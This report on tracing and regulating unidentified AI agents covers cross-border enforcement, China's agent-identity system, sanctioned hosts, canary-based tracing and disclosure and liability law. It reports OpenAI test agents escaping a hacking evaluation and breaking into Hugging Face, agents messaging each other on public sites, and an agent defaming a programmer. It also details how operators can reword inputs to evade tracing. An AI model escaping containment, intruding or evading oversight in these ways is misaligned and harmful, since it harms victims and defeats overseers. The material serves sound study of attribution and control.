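It is unclear how many people these sentences have deterred. The raids in Texas came after courts had sentenced at least eight laptop hosts, but the raids may be as much a result of better policing as of continued recruitment. Researchers expected the disruption to be short-lived, according to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*. The FBI says recruiters look for Americans in financial difficulty and tell them cover stories, such as that the worker fled the war in Ukraine. The threat of prison is unlikely to deter someone who believes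 such a story.

Idena's experience suggests that warnings may do little to help such people. From December 2020 it displayed notices during its tests to alert people whose accounts someone else controlled. Few of them took back control, perhaps because they couldn't read the notices or were content with the pay. Criminal penalties would also have been hard to impose on them, at least for an American court, since many lived in Russia or Indonesia.

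## Operating from another country

An agent's operator can also live beyond the reach of the victim's courts and spread the agent over several countries. Suppose a man in Belgrade rents a server in Frankfurt, installs OpenClaw with a Qwen model that Alibaba released in China, and uses the agent to defraud a retired teacher in Ohio. Each of these four countries can do something different about the fraud.

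### Which country can act

| Place | What the state there can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Where the operator lives (Serbia) | Arrest him, search his home and take his computers | It may have little interest in the case |
| Where the agent runs (Germany) | Order the host to name its customer, or seize the server | The name may be false, and he can rent another server |
| Where the victim is (United States) | Charge him, freeze any assets he has there, and give orders to companies that do business there | Its police can't arrest or search anyone in Serbia |
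| Where the developer released the model (China) | Set rules for the developer's future releases | It can't recall copies that people have already downloaded |

International law generally lets a state apply its criminal law to acts abroad that harm people at home, but its police need the other state's permission to work there. A US prosecutor could therefore charge a suspect abroad within weeks but never bring him to trial.

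The operator's home state has the strongest powers, but it uses them for its own reasons. In April 2025, Russian authorities arrested two founders of Aeza, a Russian hosting company. According to the security intelligence company Recorded Future (2025), the charges concerned a drug market, not the ransomware and password-stealing software that the US later accused Aeza of hosting.

Identity requirements are especially hard to enforce abroad. Many treaties on legal cooperation let a country refuse help if the act is not a crime under its own law. Fraud is a crime nearly everywhere, but running an unregistered agent is not. A country that made registration compulsory could therefore expect foreign help against a fraudster who hadn't registered, but probably not against someone whose only offence was failing to register.

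### Rules in China, the European Union and the United States

None of the three has a general rule that every agent must carry an identity. They differ more in what they offer operators who want their agents to have one.

| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must operators register their agents? | No | No | No, though the AI AGENT Act would let large platforms refuse unregistered ones |
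| What must people be told? | That AI generated the content | That they are dealing with an AI | No general federal rule |
| What identity can an agent get? | A credential from a state-run system, if it has launched as planned | None designed for agents; digital wallets for people and businesses | Credentials from private companies, such as Visa |

China's content labels are compulsory and contributed to stricter enforcement this year, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). But a label shows only that AI produced something, not who ran the AI. In June, China also published its first national standard for connecting agents, which gives them "digital ID cards", as Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*. Most Chinese national standards are recommendations, so the standard alone probably doesn't require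 anyone to get a card.

The EU's digital wallets let people hold their own credentials and choose which details to show. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), He, Shan and colleagues, who helped build China's agent-identity system, compare that system with the wallets. They argue that wallets suit agents poorly because a user can choose to disclose nothing and can't practically approve thousands of separate decisions, and because a court may have no built-in way to identify the user. They also point out that EU law forbids issuers from tracking a credential's use without permission, but current formats repeat the same signature each time, so an issuer that saw the signature could recognise the user.

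### China's agent-identity layer

The Chinese system is meant to give an agent a verified owner without revealing the owner to the websites the agent visits. It divides the information between two government bodies. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, knows the person's name but not which agents they run. The State Information Center, which is attached to China's economic planning agency, knows which agents have the same owner, without knowing who that is.

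According to He and colleagues, registration and use work as follows:

1. A person opens the State Information Center's app, which sends them to the ministry's identity service. The service checks their identity, including their face.
2. The ministry tells the centre that the person is real and supplies a reference number in place of a name. Any other organisation would get a different number for the same person.
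3. The person installs the centre's connector, a small program, on the computer where the agent runs. The agent creates a signing key, and the centre issues a credential linking that key to the person's anonymous record.
4. When the agent contacts a service that requires identification, it presents a fresh proof that a verified person or organisation stands behind it. The service checks the proof and keeps a record, but never learns the name.

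To trace an agent, a legal authority orders the centre to hand over the reference number, then orders the ministry to say whose it is. Companies register in a similar way, but with a government business register instead of the ministry.

The system is designed for agents that run on the operator's own computer, phone or cloud server, so it would supply the issuer that Reid and colleagues say self-hosted agents lack, at least for people the ministry can verify. But it can't reach operators who don't want an issuer. According to He and colleagues, the connector ensures that no agent can bypass the identity layer, which can only be true of agents that have the connector.

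Only part of this arrangement is law. A regulation in force since July 2025 governs the ministry's identity service, including the anonymous mode in which it confirms that someone is real without passing on their name. No law requires anyone to link an agent to that identity, and services may accept agents without it. He and colleagues planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026, and their paper gives no usage figures. They also recommend an independent oversight body, regular reviews of when tracing is allowed, and published statistics on how often it happens, but the paper doesn't present these as features of the system.

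The division of knowledge protects operators well against companies. A data breach at a shop would expose records of agents but not operators' names. Operators have much less protection against the state, because both bodies belong to it and no technical barrier stops an authority from ordering both to disclose their records. The system does not notify the person traced, and nobody can currently combine the two bodies' logs to check for abuse. Government agencies can also ask the centre to block all of one person's agents, and He and colleagues have not settled how that person could appeal. They acknowledge these weaknesses at length and say the design is defensible only where courts credibly restrain the authorities, but they decline to judge whether China meets that condition. All of them work for organisations involved in the system, and the lead author's company owns part of the business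 that runs it.

An operator could also pay someone else, such as a student, to pass the face check. Each person passes the check only once and can then link any number of agents, so the operator could register many agents under that person's identity.

### What happened to offshore hosts after sanctions

An operator who wants a server without an identity check can look for a permissive host abroad. PrivateAlps, a host registered in Switzerland, advertises that it has no know-your-customer (KYC) policy, according to Recorded Future. Some hosts call themselves "bulletproof" because they ignore legal demands and complaints from victims. Western police can't raid a head office in Russia, so governments have imposed sanctions. These freeze a company's assets and forbid the sanctioning country's citizens and businesses to deal with it.

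| Host | Sanctions | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Zservers | US, UK and Australia, 11 February 2025 | Dutch police seized 127 servers the next day |
| Stark Industries | EU, 20 May 2025 | Its parent company announced a new name nine days later |
| Aeza | US, 1 July 2025 | It began moving network addresses to a new company within 24 hours |
| Media Land | US and UK, 19 November 2025 | Its network was still active in late January 2026 |

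Aeza responded quickly to the US sanctions. Recorded Future found that a Serbian company appeared in the European address registry within hours of the announcement and began receiving Aeza's addresses. A British company called Hypercore appeared two days after the sanctions, and by 20 July its network had over 2,100 addresses, according to the security company Silent Push. The US and UK sanctioned Hypercore in November, more than four months after it appeared, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

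Stark started moving before the EU sanctioned it. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025) found that Stark made most of its transfers of addresses to a new Russian company on 13 April, before the press reported the EU's plans on 8 May. The EU sanctioned Stark and the two brothers behind it but not the parent company, which then moved the business to a Dutch firm. Recorded Future judged the sanctions "largely ineffective".

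Media Land may have lost some business after the UK sanctioned it. In the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025), which announced the sanctions, a senior official predicted that they would "inhibit" criminals' ability to plan and profit from attacks. Team Cymru's *MediaLand Isn't Dormant* examined a week of traffic two months after the announcement and found the network still in use, but a week of data is too little to measure how much traffic it had lost.

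Most of these measurements concern addresses, not customers, and an address can change hands in a registry while its server stays where it is. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) comes closer to measuring customers, although it studied police seizures of websites that sell attacks on other websites, not sanctions on hosts. Visits to the seized sites fell in two weeks from 20,000–25,000 a day to about 2,500. Replacement sites run by the same sellers settled at about 5,000 visits a day, or 20–25% of the earlier traffic. Some of the missing customers may have gone to competitors. Someone running an agent might also be more persistent than someone who wanted to knock a video game rival offline.

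Seizing machines did more than sanctions alone. The Record's *Dutch police say they took down 127 servers* reports that the Zservers raid followed a long investigation, so the police were not simply reacting to the previous day's announcement. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that in May 2026, almost a year after the EU sanctioned Stark, Dutch investigators arrested two men connected with its successor and seized more than 800 servers. The successor told customers that their data was gone.

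The sanctions made those arrests possible. Willkie (2026) explains that the investigators suspect the men of making resources available to entities under EU sanctions, which is a crime under a 1977 Dutch law. The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe* reports that one of them, Andrey Nesterenko, denies wrongdoing. The Dutch could act only because the servers were in the Netherlands. They could not have seized the servers Stark had moved to the Russian company.

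A company sanctioned in one country can also keep getting service from a company in another that has not sanctioned it. In November 2025 a German company, aurologic, still carried traffic for about half of the address blocks of Aeza's British branch. The US and UK had sanctioned that branch, but the EU had not. aurologic's chief executive had said that the Aeza parent company was not his contractual customer and that aurologic complied with German law. The investigative outlet VSquare later reported that Aeza was still not on the EU list and that the European Commission would not say whether it planned to add it.

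### Whether strict countries can export their rules

A country may be able to enforce its rules on a company with no offices there if it can shut the company out of its market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European version of this the "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules, sometimes worldwide, because they want European customers. By this argument, an agent service that wants customers or card payments in a country with strict identity rules has to identify its users there, wherever its servers are.

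This should work well for companies that run agents for the public. China's rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July 2026. Ten days earlier, ByteDance and Alibaba were preparing to disable users' custom agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps, as Chen (2026) reports in *Are we human?* Both companies are Chinese, so the case shows how quickly a rule can change hosted agents, but not whether it would affect companies abroad. A foreign company could also leave the market.

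Alibaba could remove agents from its own app, but not from the computers of people who had downloaded its open-weight models. The export argument gets weaker as an agent needs less from the strict country:

- **An agent that a company sells by subscription** needs customers, app stores and card payments there. The company has to comply or withdraw.
- **A self-hosted agent that uses a vendor's model** depends on a company with something to lose. The vendor could check the operator's identity, but the operator may be able to switch to a vendor that doesn't sell in the strict country.
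- **A self-hosted shopping agent** needs shops to accept it. A shop in the strict country could demand a credential, though the agent may get in by passing as a person.
- **A self-hosted agent with a local model that only reads or posts on public websites** needs no customers or payments there. A rule can reach it only through the websites, and only if they recognise it.

The man in Belgrade wants money from Ohio, so American banking rules affect him unless he gets around them with a borrowed account. MJ Rathbun's operator wasn't seeking money, so if they lived abroad, the rules most likely to affect them would have been those that applied to GitHub and the model providers.

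### Asking another country for evidence

When the evidence is abroad, investigators usually have to ask for it through mutual legal assistance, a formal process between governments. In the Frankfurt example, an American prosecutor would send a request to the US Justice Department, which would forward it to the German authorities. They would check it against German law and order the host to produce its records, which would come back by the same route.

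In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that the US took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests, and sometimes much longer. If a host deletes its connection logs after 90 days, a request that takes ten months will reach the host about seven months after the logs are gone. MJ Rathbun's agent kept running for only six days after the attack, and its operator later deleted the server.

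Several arrangements make this faster for some countries:

- **Preservation requests.** Members of the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, can ask one another to preserve data for at least 60 days while they prepare a full request. Russia and China have not joined.
- **The US CLOUD Act.** This 2018 law lets American courts order companies under US jurisdiction to produce data they control, even if they store it abroad. If the Frankfurt server belonged to Amazon, the prosecutor might not need Germany's help. The law also allows agreements under which foreign police can send orders directly to American companies, and the UK and Australia have them.
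- **The EU's e-Evidence Regulation.** Since August 2026 it has let authorities in one member state send orders directly to service providers in another, normally with a ten-day deadline, or eight hours in an emergency. It applies to providers that offer services in the EU, even if they are based elsewhere, so here market access does export a rule.

All three require a company or state to cooperate. They would not produce logs that a permissive host never kept, and they do not give foreign police access to a laptop in Belgrade.

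Investigators could use an agent credential to find out where to send their request, but they would still have to make one. Suppose an agent registered in the Chinese system defrauded a shop in Ohio, and the shop had kept the agent's proof of identity. According to He and colleagues, a victim can't find out privately who is responsible and has to start a legal tracing process. The shop would therefore have to persuade American authorities to ask for China's help, and a Chinese authority would have to order both government bodies to disclose.

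The shop might also be unable to rely on the credential. He and colleagues report that countries have no agreement to recognise one another's agent identities. They predict that countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and that the market for agents will split between the two groups. EU members already recognise many of one another's electronic identities for people, but they share laws and a court.

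Private registers could cross borders more easily. Visa can apply the same registration rules to agent companies in many countries because banks and shops already accept its terms. Browser makers likewise decide which certificate issuers to trust without a treaty. A shop in Ohio could accept an agent's credential from a private issuer in Singapore in the same way. But if the agent cheated the shop, an American court would still have to get the operator's name from Singapore.

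## Tracing an unidentified agent after it causes harm

Investigators have to work out who has an operator's name before they can ask a company or a foreign government for it. When an agent uses a vendor's model, the victim sees what the agent did and the vendor knows which account was using the model, but usually neither can link the actions to the account on their own.

Suppose an agent persuades the retired teacher in Ohio to transfer her savings. She has its messages and the details of the account that received the money, but she doesn't know which vendor to ask. The vendor has the prompts, the replies and the customer's account among the records of perhaps millions of other sessions, and doesn't know that this session was a fraud.

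Text written by an agent could sometimes help trace it. If a vendor's model wrote the post about Shambaugh, the vendor could presumably have found the session by searching its records for a sentence from the post. But an agent that breaks into a server may leave the victim no text to quote, and an operator's software can reword a model's text before sending it.

### Planting a signal for the vendor to find

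*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-step method for sending a signal, called a canary, from the victim's side into the vendor's records.

1. The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. This body puts a distinctive signal in something the agent will read. If the agent accepts messages, the body can simply reply to it. Otherwise it has to predict where the agent will go next and leave marked material there, along with a way to tell when the agent opens it.
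2. The authorised body notes when the agent read the signal. It sends the signal and a short time window to every vendor that takes part.
3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window, without showing other customers' prompts to the authorised body.
4. A vendor that finds matches ranks them for review. It can then warn or suspend the customer, or disclose the account through the proper legal process.

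In the MJ Rathbun case, GitHub could have posted a comment containing a made-up reference number on one of the agent's pull requests. The operator had spread the agent's work over several vendors, but whichever one processed the comment would have had the number in its records. The operator would not have needed to register anything or cooperate.

The method depends on vendors keeping prompts and answering requests. It also identifies only an account, and the operator may have stolen access to it from someone else.

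### Signals in exact text

The simplest signal is a string of characters unlikely to appear anywhere else, such as the return number "RMA-7T4Q19" in a customer service message. In tests, Chocron and colleagues put such codes in conversations and in a server's replies to a hacking agent, and recovered every one.

Many agents shorten a web page before passing it to the model, which sometimes removes the codes on the page. Visible text and filenames survived better than hidden labels. Even when another language model extracted the page's content, each of the eight most durable kinds of visible code reached the model more than 60% of the time.

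An operator who knows about the method can use software to reword everything the agent reads, which removes the code but keeps the meaning. Exact text is therefore useful mainly against careless operators.

### Signals carried by meaning

If an operator tries to evade tracing, the authorised body can use features of the content, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. Many callers are angry, so a single feature like that can't identify anyone, and the authorised body draws several at random from a long list and keeps its choice secret. The vendor uses a classifier, a program trained to recognise these features, to find sessions that contain enough of them.

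Chocron and colleagues tested this on computer-generated conversations, archived web pages and an agent solving hacking puzzles. The table shows their results with five features per session. The vendor had to find three of the five in conversations and four in the other two settings.

| Setting | Marked sessions found | After general rewording | After targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
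|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking puzzles | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the operator's software knows the full list of features, but not which five the authorised body drew, and replaces every feature it recognises. Replacing only some of them is a gamble. If the list has *n* features, the authorised body draws *k*, and a match requires *m*, then an operator who hides *s* of them escapes with probability

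P = Σ C(s, i) × C(n − s, k − i) ÷ C(n, k), summed from i = k − m + 1 to k

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The conversation test had a list of 30 features. An operator who hid 10 of them would escape 19% of the time, and one who hid 15 would escape half the time. To be certain of escaping, the operator would have to hide 28.

Hiding that much information should make the agent worse at its task, because the agent needs it too. If a scam victim writes that she is frightened and banks with a different company, an agent that never sees her fear or the bank's name will reply badly. In a test with nine features per conversation, targeted rewriting made messages about twice as long and removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. In the hacking test with six features, targeted rewriting cut the share of puzzles the agent solved from 39% to 17%.

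The evidence for this trade-off is incomplete because Chocron and colleagues did not measure how much targeted rewriting harmed the agent's work at the setting where it defeated the conversation test about four times in five. Using nine features and requiring four of them improved detection, but the vendor still found only 47% of rewritten conversations, compared with 99.4% of untouched ones. A scammer might accept a clumsier agent to evade detection that often.

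An operator could instead discard any message that contains enough features from the list. This prevents a match but also discards ordinary messages. In a stricter version of the conversation test, an agent that did this would have ignored 84% of unmarked conversations, so a scammer would lose most potential victims.

### False matches and the cost of searching

If 10,000 conversations are active in the window, an error rate of 1.5% gives about 150 wrong matches. The stricter test, which required six of nine features, wrongly matched 0.2% of conversations, or 20 in 10,000, but found only 79% of the marked ones.

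The authorised body could also repeat the test with newly drawn features. If the errors in each round were independent, two rounds at the 1.5% setting would leave about two wrong matches and still find the right account 93% of the time. Real errors probably wouldn't be fully independent, since some customers' conversations naturally contain many of the features. A match therefore gives the vendor a reason to look at an account, but doesn't prove that its owner did anything wrong.

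The work a search takes depends on how many sessions were active in the window, not on the size of the vendor's archive. In tests with up to 13,000 documents, the time to find an exact code rose in proportion to the number of documents. Searching by meaning takes more work because the vendor has to run a classifier on every active session. Chocron and colleagues think this is feasible because vendors already run similar classifiers for safety, but they did not test the method on a vendor's real records.

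### How Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company had removed the intruder, contacted law enforcement and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. The company still didn't know which model had powered the agents, or even whether it was open-weight.

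The agents were OpenAI's. They had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability, and OpenAI didn't know that they had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes in its technical report how the two companies found out:

- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** A security alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its own research systems. It saw no connection with Hugging Face.
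- **20 July:** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account at another company, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also come across the same storage account and the name of an internal OpenAI server.

OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July. Attribution took about a week from the end of the intrusion on 13 July and came after Hugging Face had contained the attack.

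The case was easier than many others would be because OpenAI was both the operator and the model's developer, and it voluntarily called the victim, which a criminal would not have done. The server's name might eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI anyway, but it is unclear when Hugging Face found the name.

Hugging Face might have saved several days by planting a marker in a file that the agents were likely to open and asking the main vendors to search for the marker. OpenAI would have found it only if it had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' sessions.

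The case also shows that unidentified agents can come from a company that supports identification. OpenAI signs the web requests of its ChatGPT agent, but those signatures did not help identify test agents that had escaped.

### What outside researchers found in public records

Researchers later reconstructed much of the attack without access to OpenAI's or Hugging Face's records. According to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, the work began on 11 September, when the founders of the startup Parse learned that OpenAI agents had tried to use their product in June. They searched public services that scan web links and found a dozen suspicious links from a link-shortening site. Each link led to a fragment of code and the address of the next link.

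One chain of links formed a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network. Another referred to OpenAI's internal server. The researchers collected the site's links from the period of the attack and reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of code and data. Hugging Face confirmed that the code and data matched its own evidence. However, it had not known about the list of links, which had been public for more than two months.

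Other researchers found traces of agents on more than a dozen further websites. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents left messages for one another on a chemistry wiki and wrote their database queries into a public log at Vanderbilt University. The researchers believed these agents were also OpenAI's but belonged to a different group from the Hugging Face attackers. OpenAI did not immediately comment, so this attribution was less certain than that of the Hugging Face attack, which both companies had confirmed.

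### Contacting a fleet on Tencent's cloud

Researchers also traced a group of agents while it was still running. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes the agents' more than 2,600 attempts to get data from Amap, Alibaba's map service, between 28 September and 8 October. The agents were looking for answers to everyday questions, such as which entrance to a zoo most people used. They ran their code through a public link-scanning service, which left a record of their activity.

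The researchers published early findings on 4 October and then noticed a message suggesting that the agents had read them. They added text to their web page that agents could see but people couldn't, offering to look up information. When agents began sending requests, the researchers asked them about their model, their task and who was running them.

One agent avoided saying which model it was. After the researchers helped with its question, it wrote that it was running in a "Tencent hysandbox" but refused to give further technical details "for security reasons". This matched other evidence that the code came from the cloud platform of Tencent, a large Chinese technology company.

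Tencent acknowledged the agents on 16 October, two days after the full report. According to The Straits Times' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026), the company said it had been using them to evaluate other companies' models and that the activity did not come from its own Hunyuan models. The researchers had identified the right operator but not the model. Some agents had called themselves Claude, but Eicher and colleagues think this was probably wrong.

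These investigations may make tracing look easier than it usually is. Both the Hugging Face attackers and the Tencent agents had restricted internet access, so they worked through public link shorteners and scanners that left records anyone could read. An agent on its operator's own computer normally has an ordinary internet connection, so it doesn't need such services.

### When the model runs on the operator's own machine

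Chocron and colleagues' method does not cover agents whose models run entirely on hardware the operator controls, since no vendor has a record to search. They acknowledge that an operator can evade the method by switching to a self-hosted model, though the agent may be weaker as a result.

Investigators would then have to rely on the account, network and payment records they use to find human suspects. An operator can stay out of some of these records by using a residential proxy, a borrowed account or a private cryptocurrency wallet, but has to do so every time. A single login from home or payment with a personal card may be enough to identify the operator.

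The agent can also expose its operator by mistake, for example by uploading a document that contains the operator's name or by giving the name when someone asks. Investigators would have to check the agent's answer, because the agent could be wrong or the operator could have told it to name someone else.

Planted information can still link incidents involving local agents. If investigators give a scam agent a phone number that they have used nowhere else, and a second scammer later calls it, the two scams are probably connected. Investigators can then search both scams' bank and account records, which gives them more chances to find a mistake by the operator. If police find the operator's computer, it may hold the agent's full history, unless the operator has deleted it, as the operator of MJ Rathbun did.

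Chocron and colleagues consider ordinary investigation adequate for individual incidents but too slow for large numbers of them, because each requires evidence from several organisations. There is no obvious way to speed this up without a vendor's records. The police might spend months tracing a locally run agent that stole $1 million, but they are unlikely to do the same for one that insulted a volunteer programmer.

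## Legal duties and liability of people who run unidentified agents

Finding an operator helps a victim only if the operator has broken a law or owes the victim compensation. A disclosure law can require people to identify an agent before anything goes wrong. Liability law makes people pay for harm afterwards, whether or not they had a duty to identify the agent. The disclosure laws in force mostly concern whether people know they are dealing with software, rather than who runs it. Who runs the agent does matter under liability law, but operators who are hard to find or have no money have little reason to be careful.

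### Who has to disclose an agent in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) divides it into four duties. Providers, who develop AI systems and supply them under their own name, have two of these duties, and deployers, who use the systems, have the other two.

| Who is bound | What they must do |
|---|---|
| Provider of a system that deals directly with people | Design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |
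| Provider of a system that generates text, images, sound or video | Mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated |
| Deployer of a system that reads people's emotions or sorts them by physical traits | Tell the people concerned |
| Deployer who publishes deepfakes, or AI text on matters of public interest | Label them, though text needs no label if a person reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |

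This year's Digital Omnibus amendment to the Act delayed only parts of the marking duty. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*, systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and rules on making watermark detectors work together start on 2 February 2027. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide turnover if that is higher.

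The EU's AI Act exempts people from deployers' duties when they use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity, such as having an OpenClaw agent compare train fares, so most home users have little to disclose. The exemption may not cover someone whose agent publishes accusations for anyone to read. In 2003 the EU's top court refused to apply a similar exemption in data-protection law to a Swedish woman who had put details about her fellow church workers on a public website. A court could read the AI Act the same way.

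The Act also exempts much open-source software, but not software that falls under Article 50, so the developers of an open-source agent that talks to people may have to build in disclosure. The law firm William Fry reports that the European Commission's guidelines cite bots on social networks as an example of systems this duty covers. A hobbyist who builds an agent for personal use might count as its provider, and would then not be protected by the personal exemption, which covers only deployers. None of the four duties requires anyone to name the operator.

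### California's narrower law

California's bot-disclosure law, S.B. 1001, has been in force since July 2019 and applies to individuals as well as companies. It forbids using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive them into buying or selling something or to influence their vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the law. The law does not cover an agent that only insults a programmer, even if it poses as a person.

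An earlier version of the rule would have covered nearly any bot that communicated with people. The digital rights group EFF (2018) objected that the state could hardly enforce such a rule without unmasking the anonymous people behind the bots. For example, to prove that an unlabelled account is a bot, an official might demand that its owner come forward, and the owner might turn out to be a person with good reason to stay anonymous. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment’s Threat Model* accepts that protecting speech will leave some bots unlabelled.

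### The two prohibitions in the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

A bill in Congress would go much further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), or H.R. 9915, defines a bot as any software that accesses a website, and expressly includes AI agents. A "stealth bot" is one that does so without first disclosing its identity and purpose. The bill would prohibit two things:

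1. Sending a stealth bot to a website in a way that is reasonably likely to damage, impair or burden the site's technical or commercial operation.
2. Intentionally disguising a bot as a human user "in connection with a generative AI model or service".

The lawyer Brown (2026), in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*, stresses that these are separate offences. Burdensome access can be an offence without any intention to deceive, and disguise can be one even if it is unlikely to harm the website. The table applies both bans to some simple cases.

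| Case | Burdensome access | Disguise as a human |
|---|---|---|
| An undeclared program without AI copies so many prices that a shop's website slows down | Probably illegal | Legal |
| A home user makes an OpenClaw agent look human so that it can read one page | Probably legal | Probably illegal |
| The same agent uses a misleading browser label that its owner doesn't know about | Probably legal | Probably legal, because the owner didn't intend it |
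| A reporter's simple crawler poses as a shopper to study search results | Depends on whether bad publicity counts as a commercial burden | Legal, unless the crawler uses generative AI |

The bill would apply to any "person" and has no exemption for hobbyists, journalists or researchers. The FTC could seek up to $53,000 per violation, and states could sue for compensation on behalf of their residents.

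The bill might still do little for attribution. A bot would have to disclose "its identity", which the bill doesn't define. If a label such as "OpenClaw, personal shopping" is enough, a website would learn what software had visited but not who had sent it. MJ Rathbun would probably not have violated either prohibition, because it didn't hide that it was an AI agent and one blog post was unlikely to burden GitHub.

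Representatives Laurel Lee, Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis introduced H.R. 9915 on 23 July 2026. Senators Wicker and Luján introduced a Senate version on 18 November. News/Media Alliance's *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026) reports that 131 organisations support the Senate version. Rep. Foushee's office (2026) argues that disguised bots raise websites' costs and make it harder to tell legitimate bots from malicious ones.

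In June, New York's legislature passed a related bill covering visits to news websites, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by mid-October. The bill applies to individuals and requires a label naming the software and the company behind it (Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg 2026, *Web Scraping Digest*). Someone running free software at home may not have a company to name.

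The New York bill would help with attribution by letting a news publisher get a subpoena ordering an internet provider or similar company to identify a suspected operator, without first filing a lawsuit. EFF and 17 other groups object that the publisher would not have to show any misconduct or injury. In US defamation cases, many courts require some evidence of a valid claim before unmasking an anonymous speaker.

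### Journalists and researchers who need undeclared tools

Some investigations work only if the website doesn't know about them. EFF gives the example of The Markup, a non-profit news site that used crawlers to investigate whether Amazon put its own products above competitors with higher ratings. The Markup made the crawlers look like Firefox browsers so that reporters could see the results a normal shopper would get. ProPublica used a tool that simulated an Amazon customer and found that the site steered shoppers towards more expensive products. If the reporters had identified these tools to Amazon, it could have blocked them or shown them different results.

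Supporters of disclosure could reply that the law should exempt journalists and researchers. It would be better to let them claim the exemption in court afterwards than to make them claim it when their agents visit a website. Claiming it during the visit would defeat its purpose by alerting the website's operator to the test, even if an issuer kept their names secret. Legislators would also have to decide who counts as a researcher, and the risk of a $53,000 penalty might deter students who are unsure whether they qualify.

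EFF would rather target the harm directly. It argues that overaggressive crawling, not anonymity, strains websites, and that technical limits can stop it. This argument is convincing for crawlers that slow a site down, but it is less helpful to someone an agent has defamed, because that person needs to know whom to sue.

### How a court could treat a hobbyist's agent

Suppose a hobbyist gives a self-hosted agent its own blog and tells it to promote his software. The agent falsely writes that a rival programmer stole from a charity, and she loses $100,000 worth of work. US law generally protects the blog's host from liability for what its users publish, so she has to sue the hobbyist. She could argue that he was careless, that he should pay regardless of fault, or that the agent's words were legally his own.

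Carelessness is the basis of negligence. She would have to show that he failed to take reasonable care and that this caused foreseeable harm. American courts sometimes compare the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

If reading the agent's posts before publication would have taken $500 worth of the operator's time a year, and there was a 1% chance each year of a $100,000 loss, he should have read them, because the expected loss was $1,000 a year.

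Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the legal test is whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the exact way it happened was not. Under that test, it would not be enough for MJ Rathbun's operator to say that nobody could have predicted this particular post. They also argue that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have put operators on notice. By this reasoning, the next hobbyist whose agent attacks someone will have less of an excuse than he had.

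In the US, a private person suing for defamation generally has to prove at least negligence, but a public figure has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. A hobbyist who never read the agent's post can hardly have doubted it, so a well-known victim could lose because the operator did not check what the agent published. Insults are also harder to sue over than false statements of fact, and a court might treat much of the post about Shambaugh, which accused him of prejudice and insecurity, as opinion.

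Strict liability would make the hobbyist pay even if he had been careful, as a tiger's owner generally must if it escapes and hurts someone. English defamation law is already close to this, since a publisher can be liable for a statement he reasonably believed, although the victim must show serious harm to her reputation. Blycha and colleagues call strict liability for agents an open question and warn that it could discourage people from using agents if operators have no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

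Treating the agent as a tool avoids any argument about whether software can be responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The Ninth Circuit likewise called Perplexity's shopping assistant a tool. This approach works best when the operator asked for what the agent did. The hobbyist asked for promotion, and his lawyer would stress that he did not ask for a false accusation.

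That difference matters even more in hacking cases. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes Senate testimony by Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm that US hacking laws are poorly suited to agents. The main federal law applies only to people who intentionally access a computer. If the hobbyist's agent breaks into a server he never told it to access, a prosecutor may struggle to prove that he intended the break-in.

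### California's AB 316 and the FTC's position

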